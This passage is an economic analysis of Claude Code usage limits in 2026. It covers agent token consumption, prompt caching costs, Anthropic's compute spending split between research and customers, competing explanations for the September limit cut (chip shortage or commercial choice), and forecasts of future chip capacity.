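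Because the amount an agent reads grows faster than the number of steps, users can reduce token use by splitting their work into shorter sessions. An agent reads 6.9 million tokens in total over two sessions of 50 steps, 42% less than over one session of 100. Anthropic recommends clearing the conversation between unrelated tasks for this reason. Splitting helps less if the second half of the job depends on the first, because the agent then has to open the same files again.

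### What prompt caching saves

As the model processes a token, it computes intermediate results that it uses again for later tokens. With prompt caching, the server keeps these results. If the next request starts with exactly the same text, the server loads them and processes only the new text.

Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for text the model reads from the cache. In the 100-step task, the model processes 218,000 tokens for the first time and reads the other 11.68 million from the cache. Those cached tokens cost as much as 1.17 million tokens of ordinary input, which brings the whole task to the equivalent of 1.39 million, 88% less than without a cache. Writing to the cache costs more than ordinary input, up to twice the price, which would raise the total to at most 1.6 million.

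The model's own writing accounts for little of the cost. If it writes 300 tokens per step, it produces 30,000 over the task. At five times the input price, those tokens cost as much as 150,000 input tokens, or about a tenth of the total.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they priced their sessions at the companies' published rates:

| Kind of token | Share of tokens | Share of cost |
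|---|---|---|
| Input read from the cache | 95.4% | 59.5% |
| Input processed at full price | 4.2% | 29.2% |
| Output | 0.3% | 11.2% |

Even at a tenth of the price, rereading the same text accounts for most of what an agent costs to run. Prices are only a rough guide to how much work a chip does, because they include a profit and don't rise smoothly with the length of the conversation. But they matter to subscribers because, according to Anthropic, the same requests count against their usage limits, with cached text counted at the lower rate. By this measure, splitting the 100-step task into two sessions would use about 35% less of a subscriber's allowance, not counting any files the agent had to reopen. For someone whose work divides neatly, that would more than make up for the 17% cut.

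A cache works only if the text matches from the beginning. If a user switches models or changes the effort level mid-session, the server has to process the whole conversation again. The cache also expires. For subscribers, it lasts an hour after the latest turn, according to Anthropic's documentation on Claude Code costs, but only five minutes once they start paying with usage credits. Customers who pay by the token also get five minutes by default.

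Anthropic has a good reason to keep subscribers' caches longer. If a subscriber's cache expires during lunch, Anthropic bears the cost of the repeated processing, whereas a customer on consumption pricing pays for it.

Many cache misses happen because the cache doesn't last through a user's break. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues studied, the server found 97.5% of the input in its cache when a tool result triggered the step, but 84.4% when a user did. Only 19% of the tokens that servers processed at full price were new text from the user or a tool. If caches had lasted through every break, the total cost would have been up to 12.8% lower.

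### What the cache costs in memory

The stored results take up much more room than the text. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, needs about a third of a megabyte per token at standard precision. In the 100-step task, the average request contains 119,000 tokens, and their stored results would take up 39 gigabytes. That is about half the memory of an Nvidia H100, which must also hold its share of the model. Anthropic does not publish the figure for Claude, and newer models often store much less per token.

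The server can move results to cheaper memory while a session is idle, but it must load them back before the model can continue. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much storage idle sessions would need at different waiting times. In the table, a value of 1.0 would mean that idle sessions needed as much storage as sessions in which the model was writing.

| How long the server keeps an idle cache | Input found in the cache | Storage for idle sessions |
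|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 85.4% | 0.74 |
| 5 minutes | about 94% | 1.9 |
| 1 hour | 98.6% | 5.1 |

With the one-hour cache lifetime that subscribers get, idle sessions would need five times as much storage as active ones. This estimate assumes that servers delete every cache exactly on time, which they don't do in practice.

Memory can also make a shortage worse. Tiwari and colleagues describe how a server drops one session's results to make room for another's when the caches of all the active sessions no longer fit on the chips. A few seconds later, a tool finishes and the first session needs its results back. The server then has to compute them again or fetch them from slower storage, which may push out another session's results. A few more users on a nearly full system can therefore add more work than their own requests require.

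Better software can reduce this waste. Tiwari and colleagues wrote a program that uses the type of tool call to predict how soon a session will return. A search through files usually takes a moment, while a test run may take a minute or more. Their program dropped results less than half as often as vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models, and sessions finished up to 3.5 times sooner. Anthropic uses its own software, which may already do something similar, so it might not see the same gain.

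### What multiplies the use

An agent can hand parts of a job to subagents, which work in separate conversations and report back. This can save tokens. By the formula, four subagents that take 25 steps each would read 4.4 million tokens, while one agent that takes all 100 steps would read 11.9 million. But subagents often have to reread files that the main agent has already seen. Anthropic says teams of agents use about seven times as many tokens as an ordinary session when each member plans its work before making changes.

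Running several agents also lets one person do more work in a day, which uses more tokens. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of Codex users ran at least three agents at once at some point each week.

**Unattended runs.** A user can have Claude Code check something at regular intervals, such as whether a long test has finished. Each check sends the entire conversation. If the conversation contains 200,000 tokens, a subscriber who checks every half hour uses the equivalent of 960,000 tokens a day, because the conversation is still cached at each check. Checking every two hours uses more, at least 2.4 million, because the cache expires between checks.

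**Longer tasks.** In the first half of 2026, the share of individual Codex users who set at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold, according to Johnston and colleagues. Long tasks usually need more steps, and later steps take more computing because the conversation has grown. Users can't easily tell in advance how much computing a task will take. Bai and colleagues found that about 7% of the problems that experts expected to take a person less than 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem expected to take more than an hour. The agents' forecasts of their own token use were also poor, and usually too low.

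**Larger models and more reasoning increase the cost.** At the prices Zhu and colleagues used, the same tokens cost five times as much on Opus as on Haiku, Anthropic's small model, and 1.7 times as much as on Sonnet. Users can also choose a higher effort level, which lets the model reason longer before each action. Anthropic counts this reasoning as output. Adding 2,000 reasoning tokens to each of 100 steps would cost as much as a million input tokens and make the example task about 65% more expensive.

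A coding agent that is stuck often keeps going, which uses more computing capacity. When Bai and colleagues compared repeated runs on the same problem, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and 30 times as much in extreme cases. The expensive runs weren't noticeably more successful, and the agents in them spent more time reopening and re-editing the same files. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of coding agents that repair bugs, Google's Gemini agent used 5.4 times as much input on failed repairs as on successful ones. Codex used only about a third more.

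### Why busy hours matter

A provider can't save unused chip time for later. If its users need 1,000 chips on average but 1,800 at the busiest hour, it must have 1,800 or make people wait. Since most people use Claude Code at work, demand probably peaks when working hours overlap in places with many customers, such as when it is afternoon in Europe and morning in America.

Anthropic has not published how Claude Code's use varies over the day. The best public evidence that use peaks at certain hours is the peak-hours rule Anthropic dropped in May 2026.

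Having many customers smooths out some of the variation in demand, but not if they all start work at the same time. Anthropic advises companies to reserve less capacity per developer as their teams grow, because a smaller share of a large team tends to use Claude Code at the same moment. For 200 users, it gives the example of 20,000 tokens per minute each.

Agents that run overnight can use chips that would otherwise be idle, so they may cost Anthropic little beyond electricity. But a token counts the same toward the weekly limit at 3 a.m. as at 10 a.m. Lowering the limit reduces demand during busy hours only indirectly, by making some people run out before the end of the week.

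### Why a few users can take a large share

The sessions Zhu and colleagues collected cost an average of $9.70 at published prices, but the median was $0.61. The most expensive 1% cost at least $178 each and made up at least 18% of all spending, while the cheaper half made up no more than about 3%. These figures are per session, not per person, and the developers were mostly computer scientists who built the study from their own work.

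Usage can vary even more between people than between sessions, because some people run long sessions all week. Steps in those sessions took an average of 28 seconds, including the time tools took to run. At that pace, one agent working day and night could complete about 214 tasks of 100 steps in a week. A light user might run ten sessions of 16 steps in the same week. Under the formula, with cached text at a tenth of the price, the nonstop agent would use nearly 300 times as much as the light user.

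At the Opus prices above, the nonstop agent would cost about $1,600 a week, or $7,000 a month. A subscriber who ran several could plausibly reach the "tens of thousands" that Anthropic complained of when it introduced the weekly limit in 2025. These figures use list prices, and Anthropic's own computing costs would be lower.

AI use also varies between companies. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that the top 10% of its business customers by AI use generate 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms.

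### How much developers used in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's documentation has given average costs for companies that pay by the token. The earlier figures come from a mid-2025 version of its *Manage costs effectively*.

| | Mid-2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average per developer per day | $6 | $13 (active days) |
| 90% of users stay below | $12 a day | $30 a day |
| Average per developer per month | $50–60 (with Sonnet 4) | $150–250 |

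The daily cost roughly doubled, and the monthly cost rose about threefold or more. Judging by the monthly figures, the average developer used Claude Code on 8 to 10 days a month in 2025 and on 12 to 19 in 2026. The two versions may not cover the same kinds of customers, and more expensive models could account for some of the increase. Still, Anthropic had ordered most of its September 2026 capacity at least a year earlier, when the average developer was using far less.

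The change was larger at OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to models from many companies. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) sorts customers' accounts by whether they behave like agents or like people typing. The agentic accounts' share of tokens rose from 19% in December 2025 to 79% in November 2026, when they sent 21% of requests. In October 2026, their average request contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for accounts that behaved like people.

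Token counts overstate the difference. The agentic accounts made up only 54% of spending in November, because much of what they send is cached text and many of them use cheap models. Most of OpenRouter's traffic goes to models that anyone can download, so Anthropic's customers may behave differently from OpenRouter's.

According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the median employee in its research department used 56 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. In engineering, the increase was 27-fold. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an analysis for Epoch AI, found that the researchers' use, valued at list prices, has recently kept doubling about every month. At that rate, use would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the doubling can't go on for long.

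By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026). The median is about 185 times the daily figure Anthropic gives for an average developer at its business customers. At the prices in the worked example, $2,400 would pay for about ten agents working around the clock.

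Few of Anthropic's subscribers work like that. OpenAI's researchers use their employer's models without paying the list price or hitting a subscriber's weekly limit. The $2,400 better indicates how much computing one person can put to use than how much a typical programmer needs.

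## Was capacity short, or did Anthropic give it to other uses?

Anthropic was short of chips in the summer of 2026, but largely because it had many other uses for them. In the first half of the year it spent only about a quarter of its computing budget on serving paying customers, and most of the rest probably went to research. By a rough estimate, keeping the higher Claude Code limit would have taken 1% to 5% of Anthropic's computing.

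### Research and customers share the same chips

Anthropic uses some of its chips to train and test new models, and the rest to run models for subscribers, customers who pay by the token, free users and its own staff. Until new chips arrive, it can give more capacity to one use only by giving less to another.

A large training run needs thousands of linked chips for weeks, and interrupting it delays the next model. Engineers can run smaller experiments at night on chips that serve customers during the day. An extra Claude Code session at noon therefore probably competes for chips more with other customers and small experiments than with the main training run.

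Anthropic has a strong reason to protect its research computing. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, its core business plan is to have AI help build better AI, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. If Anthropic believes this, it won't readily give up research computing to let subscribers run Claude Code for an extra day each week.

### How much computing went to research?

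Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research in the first half of 2026 and $2.4 billion on serving customers. The first figure can't be right, because it exceeds Anthropic's entire computing and infrastructure expense for the half, which was $8.945 billion according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

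The $5.6 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on computing in the second quarter fits the smaller total. Subtracting it from that total leaves $3.4 billion for the first quarter, so spending would have risen 64% between the two quarters. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) gives the same increase.

The $9.7 billion is probably Anthropic's whole research and development expense, including salaries and stock-based pay. Anthropic had $16.3 billion of revenue and an operating loss of $0.7 billion, so its costs were $17.0 billion. Subtracting $9.7 billion for research and development and $2.4 billion for serving customers leaves $4.9 billion for sales and administration, which is believable for a company of this size.

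The $2.4 billion figure is better supported. It implies that Anthropic kept 85% of its revenue after the direct cost of serving customers, which matches the margin in the headline of Palazzolo's newsletter, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Kahn also reported that this cost had risen 135% in a year, so it was about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025. Subtracting this cost from the total gives a rough split for both years.

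| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computing and infrastructure | $2.3 billion | $8.9 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.0 billion | $2.4 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Everything else, mostly research | $1.3 billion | $6.5 billion | $5.2 billion |
| Customers' share of the total | 44% | 27% | 21% |

Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between these two half-years, but only about a fifth of the increase in its computing spending went to serving paying customers. Its spending on all other computing grew fivefold.

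The split is approximate. The last category probably includes some inference for free users, which companies often count as marketing. The $2.4 billion may also include costs other than computing, such as payment fees, in which case even less was spent on computing for paying customers. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Strauss and O'Reilly. Anthropic doesn't disclose what it pays each of them, so outsiders can't tell how much it cost to serve customers who bought through those marketplaces.

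Older figures support the same conclusion, though. Epoch AI, using reporting by The Information, estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Inference therefore took about 40% of that spending, compared with at most 27% of a much bigger budget in early 2026.

Raising the limit from 125 to 150 might have cost Anthropic about $130 million, a little over 1% of the $9.9 billion it spent on computing in the third quarter. If customers still got 27% of that computing, serving them cost about $2.6 billion. The higher limit lets a subscriber use at most 20% more, so the increase would have cost about $530 million, or 5% of computing spending, even if every customer had been a subscriber who used the full limit. The $130 million estimate rests on a more realistic guess that subscribers account for half of customers' use, and that people who reach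 the limit account for half of subscribers' use.

These estimates could be too low, because Anthropic planned to use the SpaceX chips it rented in May mostly for subscribers. If customers' share of computing rose to half in the third quarter, the upper estimate would be 10%. Even then, Anthropic could have supported a limit of 150 by giving subscribers some of the chips it used for research.

A permanent limit also commits Anthropic to serving future subscribers. The estimates above cover one quarter, and subscriber numbers were growing quickly.

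### Which customers bring in the money?

Consumption fees brought in $13.1 billion, about 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue, and Kahn attributes them to enterprise customers. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company's finances, puts revenue for the first nine months at $26.3 billion from consumption and $6.9 billion from subscriptions. Subtracting the first half leaves $13.2 billion in consumption fees for the third quarter, when the promotion was running for all but 17 days.

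| Type of revenue | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption | $13.1 billion | $13.2 billion |
| Subscriptions | $3.2 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Subscriptions' share | 20% | 22% |

Subscribers paid Anthropic more in those three months than in the previous six. Since plan prices did not change, Anthropic must have had many more subscribers, or many more on the expensive plans. Either would have increased the load on its chips. Subscription revenue also grew slightly faster than consumption revenue, so the higher limit may have helped to sell subscriptions.

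Most revenue still came from a small number of large customers. In the year to September, 11,900 customers paid at least $100,000 each. They accounted for $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. According to Sacra, the remaining 26% came from about 40 million smaller customers, who paid an average of $230 a year, slightly less than the price of a year of the Pro plan.

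Many of these large customers can also leave at short notice. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of revenue under contract but not yet earned, less than it takes in in a quarter. Anthropic could lose a customer worth millions of dollars if Claude became slow at busy times, so it has good reason to limit subscribers first.

### What does an hour of chip time earn?

Anthropic doesn't publish what it earns per chip, so this example is illustrative. The 100-step coding task from the discussion of coding agents costs as much as 1.536 million ordinary input tokens, with cached text and output counted at their own prices. Sacra lists Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for complex coding, at $4 per million input tokens, so the task costs a customer about $6.14.

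If one chip can do four such tasks in an hour, a customer who pays by the token brings in about $24.60 per chip-hour. Four is an assumption, but it gives a plausible ratio of cost to revenue. Anthropic paid SpaceX about $5.27 per chip-hour in June, or about a fifth of $24.60, and serving customers actually cost it 15% of revenue in the first half.

The heavy subscriber in the example is the Hacker News commenter with several $200 accounts, who estimates that each one buys $3,000 worth of tokens.

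| Customer | Pays per month | Use at token prices | Earned per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business at the full token price | $3,000 | $3,000 | $24.60 |
| Business with a 20% discount | $2,400 | $3,000 | $19.70 |
| Heavy subscriber, limit at 150 | $200 | $3,000 | $1.60 |
| Heavy subscriber, limit at 125 | $200 | $2,500 | $2.00 |
| Light subscriber on the same plan | $200 | $300 | $16.40 |

Anthropic earns 15 times as much from an hour of chip time when the business uses it as when the heavy subscriber does. That ratio depends on the commenter's estimate but not on how many tasks a chip can do. After the September cut, the ratio was still 12.5 to 1, so the cut did little to make the heaviest users profitable.

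Anthropic can make money on a subscription plan while losing money on its heaviest users, because light users make up the difference. With chips at $5.27 an hour, a $200 subscription covers the cost of the chips if the subscriber uses less than about $930 worth of tokens a month. A group of nine light subscribers and one heavy one earns about $8.60 per chip-hour, well above the rent.

The example also leaves out other uses for the chips. PitchBook (2026), in an analysis of AI prices, stresses that the real cost of a token depends on how fully the provider uses its chips. A subscriber's extra task costs Anthropic little more than electricity if the chip would otherwise be idle, but $6.14 in lost sales if the chip is full and a paying business has to wait. Anthropic therefore has a much stronger commercial reason to limit subscribers when chips are scarce.

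### Why limit use and keep the price?

Anthropic could have left the limit at 150 and charged more, but a higher price would have affected every subscriber on a plan, not only those who reach the lower limit.

A price increase also tends to drive away light users first, because they get the least for their money, while heavy users stay because even the higher price is a bargain. The same ten subscribers pay $2,000 a month and use $5,700 worth of tokens. If Anthropic raised the price to $240 and two light users left, its revenue would fall to $1,920 and use would fall by 11%. If it lowered the limit by a sixth instead, use would fall by 9%, and it would keep all ten subscribers and the full $2,000.

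A limit is also easier to reverse than a price increase. Anthropic can raise the limit when chips arrive, and users will be pleased. If it raised the price and lowered it a few months later, people who had paid the higher price might want refunds.

All of this applies whether a company wants to save chips or money, so Anthropic's decision to keep its prices isn't evidence for either motive.

### The case for a shortage

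On August 18, eleven days before it announced the cut, Anthropic warned that capacity was tight but said it hoped to keep the higher limit. It had little to gain by raising subscribers' hopes if it had already decided to spend less on them.

Anthropic's prospectus supports the warning. The company told investors that it depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" and that the market for this compute is "intensely competitive", as quoted by Forlini. It also said that limited computing had constrained it for years. These statements deserve more trust than a post on X because investors can sue a company for misleading them in a prospectus.

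Anthropic's spending is even better evidence of a shortage, because the company would have had no reason to spend $5 billion on expensive short-term computing in the third quarter if it already had enough chips. The peak-hours rule that it dropped in May also suggests a shortage, at least in the spring. Reports of outages and slow responses would be weaker evidence, because faulty software also causes them.

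Anthropic's costs strengthen the argument that capacity was short. Strauss and O'Reilly compare the company to an airline that leases its planes months ahead and pays for them whether or not the seats are full. If Anthropic's chips had been idle, it would still have had to pay for them, so limiting subscribers would have saved very little. The cut makes most sense if the chips were in full use.

Supporters of the commercial explanation can reply that capacity was full because Anthropic was using most of it for its own work. The sentence from the prospectus covers computing to "develop, train, improve, and deploy" models, and the first three are mostly research. If a company always wants more computing for research, it will be short however many chips it has.

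Anthropic could also have tried to outbid other users for chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the leading AI developers together probably used less than half. But much of the rest was probably unavailable at any reasonable price, because its owners needed it for their own products or had already rented it out.

The August warning also doesn't prove that Anthropic was short of chips. Customers accept a chip shortage more easily than being told they cost too much to serve, so a company might cite a shortage even if cost was the real reason.

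### The case for a commercial choice

The promotion had achieved its purpose by September. It had run for four months, twice as long as Anthropic first announced, while subscription revenue grew quickly. Anthropic could have ended it for that reason even if it had enough computing capacity to continue.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell about 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) explains that the company gives investors a measure called compute efficiency, which is its revenue divided by its computing and infrastructure costs. The ratio fell from 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.72 in the third, according to Sacra. Extra use by flat-price subscribers increases costs without increasing revenue, so a lower limit should help the ratio recover.

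Limits can also bring in money directly. A heavy subscriber who loses $500 worth of use a month can buy it back at metered prices. If the subscriber cancels, Anthropic loses $200 a month. Each subscriber who buys back the lost use therefore offsets the revenue lost from two and a half cancellations, which also free up chips.

Anthropic made two other decisions that quarter that encouraged more use, which a company severely short of chips would normally avoid. First, it reduced some of its token prices. Nolan reported that price reductions for new model versions and contractual discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Second, in September, the month of the cut, Anthropic began merging its office agent Cowork with ordinary chat for Pro and Max subscribers. According to Sacra, the merged product lets them hand over longer tasks and schedule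 recurring work.

The timing of the share offering fits less well. Anthropic sent regulators a private draft of its prospectus by June 1, according to EconoTimes. It was already planning to go public when it extended the promotion four times, so something else must have changed by late August. The lower limit applied for only the last 17 days of the third quarter, and investors had no later results when they bought shares. By the rough estimate above, it would have saved at most about $100 million in those days, or 1% of the quarter's computing bill.

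Investors were probably watching growth more closely than margins, so annoying subscribers was a risky way to impress them. Parekh wrote that by late October, after Anthropic had shown investors its slower third-quarter growth, some were talking about a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion instead of the $2 trillion mentioned earlier.

The new limit also fits poorly with this explanation. If Anthropic had only wanted to save money, it could have let the promotion end and returned to 100, as it had always said it would. It chose 125, so it either had some spare capacity to share out or was afraid of losing subscribers to competitors.

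Prices may have fallen because newer models need less computing per token. PitchBook points out that a lower price reflects either better economics or a subsidy, and it's impossible to tell which from the $600 million alone. Some of the discounts probably came from contracts Anthropic signed before the summer. Kahn reported that Anthropic offers lower token prices to companies that commit to a minimum spend over several years, and it has to honor those prices even when chips are short.

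### Did a lack of chips slow Anthropic's growth?

Anthropic's revenue rose 144% to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% to $17.0 billion in the third. In dollars, the quarterly increase shrank from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. This slowdown fits both explanations for the September cut. Anthropic may have looked for savings because customers were losing interest, or its growth may have slowed because it had run out of chips to meet demand.

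Mowshowitz blames weak demand, arguing that Claude's practical quality had slipped relative to its competitors. He says many users disliked three successive versions of Opus, some customers objected to how long Anthropic keeps data from Fable, and OpenAI released an impressive model. Others say customers use less AI in the third quarter for seasonal reasons, presumably including the summer holidays.

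Comparing supply with sales gives some support to the view that capacity was short. Anthropic's computing costs rose 77% in the third quarter, but much of the increase came from higher prices. At the price of the Nscale and Lambda deals, the same computing would have cost roughly $7.3 billion to $8.1 billion, 31% to 45% more than in the second quarter. Without the $600 million in price reductions, Anthropic's revenue would have risen 52%. Customers' use therefore seems to have grown at least as fast as Anthropic's supply of chips, as one would expect if a shortage of chips were limiting sales.

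This calculation is rough. Some of the second quarter's computing was expensive too, so supply may have grown faster than calculated. More efficient models would also let Anthropic sell more tokens from the same chips.

The commercial explanation tends to overlook that weak demand would also have left Anthropic with spare chips. If businesses had bought fewer tokens than Anthropic expected, keeping subscribers' limit at 150 would have cost almost nothing. Lowering it would then have saved money only if Anthropic rented fewer short-term chips as a result, but in the autumn it signed up for more of them.

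Capacity was probably short, and Anthropic probably also gave some of it to other uses. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue (its current rate of sales projected over a full year) rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October. That 23% rise in about three months was another slowdown in growth, and a shortage alone would not explain it well, because Anthropic's supply of chips was still growing. Anthropic had also warned investors to expect slower growth as it got bigger, and no company can keep more than doubling its revenue every quarter for long.

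### What rivals were doing

OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor in coding agents, was cutting its token prices. Sacra describes the cuts as aggressive and aimed at developers. In the week ending August 18, the day of Anthropic's warning, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third on OpenRouter by tokens used, and Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. OpenRouter has warned that token counts don't translate directly into users or spending.

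OpenAI's price cuts suggest that Anthropic's problem was at least partly specific to Anthropic, because OpenAI would have had little reason to attract more use if chips had been equally scarce everywhere. Anthropic's cautious planning in 2025 would explain this, since it had ordered chips for a much smaller business. But OpenAI may also have cut prices because it was willing to accept lower profits to win back developers, or because its model needed less computing.

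The cuts made lowering the Claude Code limit riskier for Anthropic. According to Sacra, companies often use both firms' models and move work between them after each release. A subscriber who reaches the Claude Code limit before the week ends can switch to OpenAI's Codex and may not come back. If Anthropic lowered its limit despite this risk, it probably had a pressing reason.

Codex has had five-hour and weekly limits on ChatGPT plans since 2025. They are hard to compare with Claude Code's because the same task can use a different number of tokens with each model, and a company may offer a larger allowance because its model needs less computing rather than because it has more chips. It would be more informative to know whether OpenAI tightened or loosened its limits while Anthropic was tightening Claude Code's. If OpenAI had tightened them, an industry-wide shortage would be more likely,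 and if it had loosened them, the cause would more likely lie with Anthropic.

The coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot show that a company can have good reasons to limit use even when it is not short of chips. In June 2025, Cursor replaced the monthly number of requests in its $20 plan with an allowance measured in dollars of model use. Cursor bought most of its AI from model companies by the token, so its bill rose when users ran longer tasks. GitHub began charging Copilot subscribers that same month for requests to its more expensive models beyond a monthly allowance. GitHub's case is less clear because its owner, Microsoft, also runs the data centers.

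Cursor later found another way to control that bill. It built its own coding model, Composer 2.5, on Kimi K2.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot lets anyone download. Sacra notes that such models give coding tools more control over the cost of inference. Anthropic can't cut its costs this way because it sells access to its own best models, so it has to make them cheaper to run, add chips or limit use.

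### What each explanation would predict

Most of the known facts fit both explanations, but some fit one better. The last column is a judgment about which.

| Fact | If chips were short | If it was a commercial choice | Fits better with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic warned of tight capacity on August 18 | an honest warning | a reason customers would accept | shortage, slightly |
| It bought $5 billion of expensive short-term computing | expected | hard to explain, unless the chips were for other uses | shortage |
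| It set the limit at 125 instead of 100 | the most it could sustain | enough to keep subscribers from leaving | neither |
| It cut only flat-price plans | protects the best-paying work | saves money on subscribers | neither |
| It reduced token prices | surprising, unless new models need less computing | a response to competition | commercial choice, slightly |
| It gave subscribers a new agent for long tasks in September | surprising | attracts subscribers, whose total use it can still cap | commercial choice, slightly |
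| Revenue growth slowed to 47% | too few chips to sell | pressure to earn more from each user | neither |
| It removed the five-hour limit on the $200 plan in October | crowding had eased | weekly cost was the main concern | commercial choice, slightly |

The short-term computing is the strongest evidence because Anthropic spent billions of dollars on it. The price cuts and the new agent are weaker evidence because large companies often go ahead with launches and contracts they planned months earlier.

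Anthropic could settle much of the question with figures it already has. Strauss and O'Reilly note that the prospectus omits how many tokens Anthropic's models process, what each token costs, and how much of its contracted capacity suppliers have delivered or customers are using. They want regulators to require such figures, just as regulators already require oil and gas companies to report how much they produce and what it costs. The most useful number would be the share of inference chips in use at the busiest hour of each day in late August. A share close to 100% would mean that Anthropic had no room for more Claude Code use without taking chips from research, while 70% would mean that it chose not to leave the limit at 150 even though it had the capacity to do so.

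## Will the limits ease when the new capacity arrives?

The limits will ease only if the computing available to subscribers grows faster than the amount they want to use. On plausible assumptions, Anthropic's chips could do 2.5 to 4.6 times as much work at the end of 2027 as a year earlier, while subscribers' demand grows to 3 to 6 times its earlier level, so the limits could ease or tighten. They would almost certainly ease if Anthropic's business customers bought much less than it expects, but Anthropic would then be paying for chips it didn't need.

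### Is the world adding chips fast enough?

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens per second the world's newest Nvidia chips could have generated at the end of 2025 if all of them had run the large open model Kimi K2.6. The estimate depends heavily on how much input the model has to process first.

| Tokens read per request | Tokens written per request | Tokens the chips could write per second |
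|---|---|---|
| 8,000 (general use) | 1,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 (agents) | 1,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 (agents with long conversations) | 1,000 | 500 million |

Epoch AI calculated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as much as engineers at Meta or Apple reportedly do, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second. The chips could easily supply that for short requests, but perhaps not for long agent sessions.

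Demand also seems to be growing faster than supply. Epoch AI estimated that capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens processed, both at Google and worldwide, was growing about tenfold. At those rates, a provider with twice the capacity it needed would run out in about eight months. Li's newer estimate, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, is more favorable. It covers capacity for running agents, which grew much faster than the chips' raw computing power (2.6-fold). Even with 4.6-fold growth in capacity, the same provider would run out in about 11 months.

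The tenfold figure probably overstates the demand for chips, because it counts tokens from models of every size. A token in a Google search summary takes far less computing than one from Opus.

Anthropic's computing capacity can grow faster than the industry's for a while if the company takes a larger share of the chips. Its spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. But other companies want those chips too. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and its customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

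More people are using AI, and they can give it longer jobs. Near-daily use has more than doubled, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. METR, which tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on the time a skilled person would need. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that this length was about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026. The length is doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. People won't necessarily hand over jobs that are ten times as long, but those who do will use far more tokens.

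### How much cheaper is AI getting?

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

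The 13-fold figure applies to someone who wants the same quality each year and always switches to the cheapest model that provides it. Most programmers want better code and move to better models, so Claude Code's costs probably won't fall that fast. If they did, Anthropic could raise the limits greatly.

Two other studies use measures closer to what customers pay. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), Louis Zhu compares the list prices of hundreds of models with their benchmark scores. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) weights prices by how much people use each model.

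| What is compared | Change per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a fixed test score | −92% (13-fold) | Roodman and Bye |
| Price per token at equal quality, weighted by use | about −70% | *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* |
| List price per token at equal quality | about −40% | Louis Zhu |
| Average price buyers pay per token | −17% | *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* |
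| List price of the same model over time | about −7% | Louis Zhu |

The average price paid is the best guide for Claude Code because it includes the move to better models. A 17% fall in that price would allow about 20% more tokens for the same money, roughly enough to raise the weekly limit from 125 back to 150. But prices are only a rough guide to Anthropic's costs, and agents use more tokens per task each year. Louis Zhu found no clear evidence that the price of a completed task had fallen at equal quality, although the data on tasks were limited.

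Zhu also found that list prices at equal quality stopped falling between January and July 2026, as one would expect in a shortage. But the estimate is too uncertain to rule out that they kept falling. OpenAI's price cuts and Anthropic's reductions in the third quarter suggest that any pause was short.

### Why cheaper use can raise total use

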